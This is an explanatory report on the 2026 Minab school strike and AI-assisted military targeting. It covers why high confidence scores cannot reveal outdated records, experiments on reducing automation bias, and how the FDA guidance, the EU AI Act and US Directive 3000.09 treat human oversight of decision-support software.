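On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths. The United States had not formally accepted responsibility by late September, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

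Early reports attributed the deadly school strike in Iran to human error and outdated data. According to Futurism, The New York Times reported in March that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials called the strike a human error, though investigators were still examining whether AI had played a part. A Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also pointed to an intelligence error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion. All three reports relied on unnamed sources.

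In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review of the Minab school strike, relying on officials who knew its findings. According to Chennamkulath (2026), who summarises the report in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed separating walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings that had been there for years. Some analysts had noticed these changes, but nobody had entered them in the database. The review also cited compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter that relays the same report, adds staffing cuts, including cuts to the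 office responsible for protecting civilians.

| Explanation | Reported in March | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date record of the site | Yes | Yes |
| Human error | Yes | Yes, including analysts' findings that never reached the database |
| Overreliance on AI | Under investigation | Yes |
| Too little time and too few staff | Not a main finding | Yes |

The two sets of reports can be reconciled. An outdated record explains why the school became a target. Reliance on AI could explain why nobody caught the mistake, if the faster process left out a step in which someone would have compared recent images with old ones. Semafor reports that analysts could have made this comparison, but that it was unclear whether anyone asked for it. Without it, reviewers with the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

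The September account deserves more weight on the sequence of failures because it draws on a longer inquiry. It is weaker evidence on how much the AI mattered, since officials may shift blame to protect either their colleagues or the program. "Overreliance" could mean that staff ignored a visible warning, that they skipped a check because they thought the software did it, or that commanders planned more strikes than anyone could check. Each would call for a different remedy. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a further Bloomberg claim that Maven recommended the site as a target. A program could do that without misreading any image, by ranking a site that the database already listed as military.

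### Why a high score could not reveal the old record

If a classifier's input includes a record listing a site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the classifier may correctly classify such a facility as a military target and give the site a very high score. The score doesn't reflect whether the record is still true unless the developers built in a way to check.

Suppose that 5% of the records in a database are out of date, and that one in five of the sites they describe is still military. The program treats every record as true, so a higher score would help little.

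| Confidence if the record is true | Real chance that the site is military |
|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% |
| 99% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 96.0% |

However high the score, the real chance that a target is correct cannot exceed 96%, because the remaining 4% comes from sites whose records are wrong. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99.99% would remove many doubtful sites but not the ones with wrong records. On a day with 1,000 strikes, about 40 of the targets would be sites with wrong records.

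Testing the program's calibration would not necessarily expose the problem either. If testers check its answers against the same database, an answer that matches an outdated record counts as correct. The program can then appear perfectly calibrated while being wrong about every site that has changed use. More feeds help only if they are independent of the record. Otherwise analysts may count the same evidence twice, as the Patriot crew could have done in 2003.

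Current images or a public map could have contradicted the record. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. In each case, the useful signal would have been a disagreement between sources or the date someone last checked the site. A single confidence figure can hide both. The doubt here was about the record, whereas the Air Force's experimental program had misread the images.

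### Changes since Minab and later findings

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff use more public information, and planners must do more to review and refresh targets before a strike. Officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders make the decisions. The system still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error an analyst finds in Maven can remain in the records planners use next.

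No one has published a test of the new flags, which also depend on a threshold. If five of 1,000 planned targets had dangerously outdated records, a check that caught four of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other targets would produce about 104 flags, of which only one in 26 would be correct. Reviewers could begin to dismiss the flags unless they had time to look at new images for each. Even so, the flags are meant to catch the kind of error that occurred in Minab, and a hundred extra reviews is a small burden compared with an attack on a school.

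The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the need to examine failures going back years had delayed their release. Members of Congress demanded their release in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, by which time the UN mission had found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That day, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. This would not settle the role of AI, because a person can make the final decision after reading a screen that shows a school as a military base.

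## Remedies that have been tested and rules that apply

No one has published a test of the flags that the Pentagon added to Maven after the Minab strike, but researchers have tested several other ways of making operators check a system's output. Calibrated confidence figures, graded alarms and prediction sets, covered earlier, change how a system reports uncertainty. The remedies below mostly change when operators see the output, what they have learned about its errors, and whether their conclusions are challenged.

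### Judging before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people must think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online participants who had to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with these designs than when a suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

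These were lay people making choices about food. In the nearest test on specialists, by Pesapane's team, a wrong category misled six radiologists about as often when they saw it after forming their own view as when they saw it before. Six readers are too few to settle the matter, but the result does not suggest a large gain from showing the category later.

Judging first can also make operators less likely to take good advice. In *Believing or doubting*, a review from the French data protection authority's research lab, Barot (2024) points out that people who have already decided may find it hard to change their minds. She thinks the method suits operators who are still unsure. She also favours having the human and the program judge separately, with a third party settling disagreements, ideally without knowing which opinion is the program's. Hiding the source may matter, since clinicians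 in the Stockholm screening trial were much less willing to act on the program's flags than on a radiologist's.

The main drawback is the extra time. In the 10,000-case example, an operator who judges every case before seeing the output reads 10,000 cases instead of 585, about 17 times as many. Judging only the flagged cases doesn't help, because the operator then knows that the classifier flagged each one. The method therefore suits breast screening, where radiologists already read every image, much better than a sepsis alarm.

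### Telling operators about errors

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Before starting, participants received general information, a warning that the system could make errors, or a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. Those who received the warning checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly and thought more highly of their own decisions. The reminder about responsibility had no such effect.

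Kupfer and colleagues recommend warning users about errors. In their hiring experiment, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do more of both. The experiment shows that a warning increases checking, but it is weaker evidence that a warning improves decisions, and results from hiring may not apply to intensive care.

Other results are less favourable to warnings. Most of Skitka's students followed their aid's wrong instructions, although they knew it made mistakes. Nearly all the pilots in the simulated engine fire shut down an engine, even though they knew how to confirm a real fire.

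Holding people accountable for their decisions seems to work better than telling them they are responsible. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Seeing an aid fail during training may also help. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail a few times during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly.

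Operators who see a classifier's mistakes may start rejecting its good advice. Barot describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even when these had up to twice the algorithm's error. Showing radiologists a program's worst misses could have the same effect unless they also learn how often it is right.

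### Planting known test cases

Airport X-ray machines can insert the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message explains that it was a test. The machine records each hit or miss. This method, called threat image projection, gives screeners practice and feedback that real bombs are too rare to provide.

It is well documented that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies that failed. They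 succeeded by interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

The later experiments also showed that people require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, even though they do not get worse at seeing them. Test cases reduce the amount of evidence people require, so one drawback is more false alarms.

Planting enough test cases to make a difference can add a lot of work. The classifier in the 10,000-case example leaves 9,415 cases unflagged, including 10 that it should have flagged. To raise the share of such cases to one in ten, a hospital would have to add about 1,035 tests, giving staff 11% more cases to read. Nearly everything they then found would be a test, and they might come to treat any discovery as an exercise. Airports can tell staff in a second, with a message on the screen, that a find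 was a test. A hospital would have to make sure that nobody ordered a biopsy for a fictitious patient.

Test cases are probably more useful as a measuring tool. If a department plants 100 and its staff miss 30, it can estimate that they miss between about 21% and 39% of similar cases. None of the hospital records covered earlier gives a comparable figure for missed cases. The estimate applies only to real dangers that resemble the planted ones, so a test that uses old images of bombs is a poor guide to how often staff would miss a new design.

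### Withholding an answer in the middle

A program can answer when its score is very high or very low and leave the cases in between to a person. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, used past British mammograms to estimate the benefit. A second program that chose between relying on the AI and deferring to clinicians would have reduced false positives by 25%, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

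That estimate assumes that clinicians would decide as they had before. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) showed that people decide differently depending on what they are told about the AI. Participants looked for animals in wildlife-camera photographs, including some that an AI had deferred to them because it was unreliable on those images. They did significantly better when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its answer.

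In Germany's PRAIM study, the program showed radiologists nothing for mammograms that fell between its two cut-offs, which in practice gave them a middle band. But the study evaluated this feature together with the tags and safety-net warnings, so it cannot show what the middle band contributed.

Withholding answers also discards information. Suppose the classifier in the 10,000-case example gives answers only for the 25 strongest cases and the 9,415 weakest. That leaves 560 cases without an answer, and one in eight of them is real. Of these 560, 70 have a 30% chance of being real and the other 490 have a 10% chance, but the operator can no longer tell which are which. If action is justified above a 20% chance, it is justified only for the 70.

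### Prompts that challenge a conclusion

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which operators follow the system without looking at evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they have seen that evidence and follow the system anyway. Reminders to check for contradicting evidence should help only with the weak form.

For both forms, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx propose adding friction through reflection machines and defeaters. A reflection machine asks operators about the decision they are making, for instance which findings support it. A defeater is information that counts against a conclusion, such as a note that the program performed poorly on patients like this one. The proposal rests on a philosophical argument that deferring to a machine undermines people's autonomy and their duty to exercise judgment. That argument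 does not show how many errors the tools would prevent in a hospital.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested something close to a reflection machine in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023). The 204 participants were significantly better at spotting logically flawed statements when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it explained the flaw outright. The participants were again lay people, and the AI was always right, so they never had to resist bad advice.

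The best trial of a prompt that challenges professionals' judgment is PRAIM's safety net, which warned radiologists 2,233 times when they had seen nothing suspicious and led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those warnings pushed radiologists towards the program's assessment. A remedy for automation bias in targeting would have to push trained staff to doubt a program they agree with, and the evidence covered here includes no comparable trial of such a prompt.

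### The FDA's guidance on decision support

American law has excluded some clinical software from the definition of a medical device since December 2016. The FDA explains in guidance reissued on 29 January 2026 how it interprets that exclusion. The guidance is not binding. It does not fix thresholds; it determines which products the agency concentrates on. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

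1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment with options or recommendations, and does not issue a specific directive.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

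Mammography programs fail the first criterion. Risk scores are harder to place. The 2022 version of the guidance put a risk score for a specific disease outside the exemption, because it is a specific output. Under the current version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single output if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples show how much depends on time:

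| Treated leniently | Still a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart problems, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same program, predicting the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to trigger urgent care |
| A suggested treatment path for chronic back pain | The same for back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment |

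An alarm for stroke or sepsis also remains a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their public briefing slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the agency no longer uses urgency to judge the third criterion but still weighs it under the fourth. National Law Review notes that the guidance still contains wording that ties urgency to the third criterion, possibly by mistake, and that "time-critical" could describe much of health care.

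The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for this approach and says urgency makes it worse because people have no time to consider other information. It therefore recommends that exempt software describe its inputs, development data and validation results in plain language, and identify any missing or corrupted data for the patient. One example in the guidance, a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, fails the fourth criterion because its makers do not disclose which variables drove a recommendation, although they do disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites.

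The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), says the revision offers helpful clarifications but not fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, object that the agency made more than minor changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

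Calibration is a more substantive worry. The lenient column includes simple heart-risk calculators, whose risk estimates can be badly wrong. NICE Framingham, described earlier, would have selected almost twice as many men for treatment as another calculator that ranked patients about equally well. A doctor who read the validation results might notice such a problem, but under this policy no FDA reviewer has to check for it before the product goes on sale.

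### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes several demands of "high-risk" systems that bear directly on thresholds and displays:

- Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, the circumstances that could reduce it, and how to interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.
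- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

None of this applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponing the rules for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles.

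| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as a program that classifies emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The argument for waiting is that "appropriate" accuracy means little without technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them, and that the law will presume companies comply if they follow them. Until then, providers and deployers must still take measures to help their staff understand AI. It is uncertain whether such training reduces errors. Barot cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians more familiar with machine-learning systems followed the systems' recommendations less often, whether they were right or wrong.

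European data protection law already limits human review that is only a formality. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a credit score from the German company SCHUFA. According to Barot's summary, a bank employee formally made each decision but always relied on the score, so the court treated the score itself as an automated decision. An organisation that approves every flag without reading it could face a similar argument.

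The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a program like Lavender or Maven without meeting any of these requirements.

### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The American military's main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The interface must be understandable to trained operators and give them clear feedback on the system's status. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive sets no minimum accuracy and does not require the interface to display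 confidence levels.

The text dates from 25 January 2023 and is under revision. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year to keep pace with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That deadline fell in early September, and a new text could change any of the requirements above. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to warn against a rapid rewrite that would shorten testing or reduce operators' ability to exercise judgment.

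Advocates of the 2023 version of the directive told Breaking Defense that its flowchart and new working group clarified the process for getting weapons approved without imposing major new limits on development. Critics objected to the lack of limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

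For confidence displays, the larger gap is that the directive governs weapons, so a program that suggests targets on a map, as Maven does, may fall outside it even if its suggestions lead to strikes within minutes. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, because people already confuse several terms for weapons with different degrees of human control.

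### Which rules rest on evidence

The table sets some of these requirements beside the closest experiment covered in this or earlier sections.

| Requirement | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let professionals review the basis of advice (FDA) | Law-school questions with an AI's explanations | Accuracy of 72.5%, against 48.5% with the answer alone; no significant gain on visual puzzles |
| State accuracy in the instructions (EU) | Friend-or-foe aid for infantry | People relied on the aid appropriately once they knew its reliability |
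| Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias (EU) | Error warning tested by Kupfer and colleagues | More checking, but no proof of better decisions |
| Test under realistic conditions (US directive) | Satellite images with added cloud | Accuracy collapsed and confidence fell much less |

Realistic testing has the strongest support, because good results on familiar images don't reliably predict results on new ones. Letting people review the reasons for a classifier's advice is also well supported, provided they can check those reasons. Stating a classifier's accuracy helps only if the figure applies where the classifier is used, because the share of flags that are false depends on the base rate there.

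The duty to enable awareness comes closest to assuming that operators warned about over-reliance will resist it. Article 14 does not rely on awareness alone, because it also requires that people can interpret, override and stop the system. But being able to override a system does not mean that people will, and the pilots who shut down an engine could have overridden their display too. The Act also concentrates on over-reliance, although Barot finds that research documents both excessive trust and excessive distrust. An operator trained only to distrust a good program may do more harm than one who follows it.

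The FDA's policy is sounder than its claim that urgency increases automation bias. The guidance cites only one conference paper, from 2004, for this claim. Later experiments on time pressure gave mixed results, and Copenhagen's dispatchers, who had seconds to act, tended to disregard correct alerts. A simpler argument can support the policy. A nurse with no time to review an alarm cannot catch its errors, so someone should examine the alarm beforehand. For example, the first version of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan.

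Lack of time also limits how much any warning can help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that if the officers who approved Lavender's targets had no reasonable chance to verify them, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system by those who ran it that way, not to automation bias. The FDA's guidance, the AI Act and the Pentagon's directive set no minimum review time or maximum number of flags per operator. Such limits would have to differ between mammograms and air strikes, and slow review is not necessarily careful. But an inspector could use a system's logs to check whether the limits were met, which would be much harder with a duty to remain aware.
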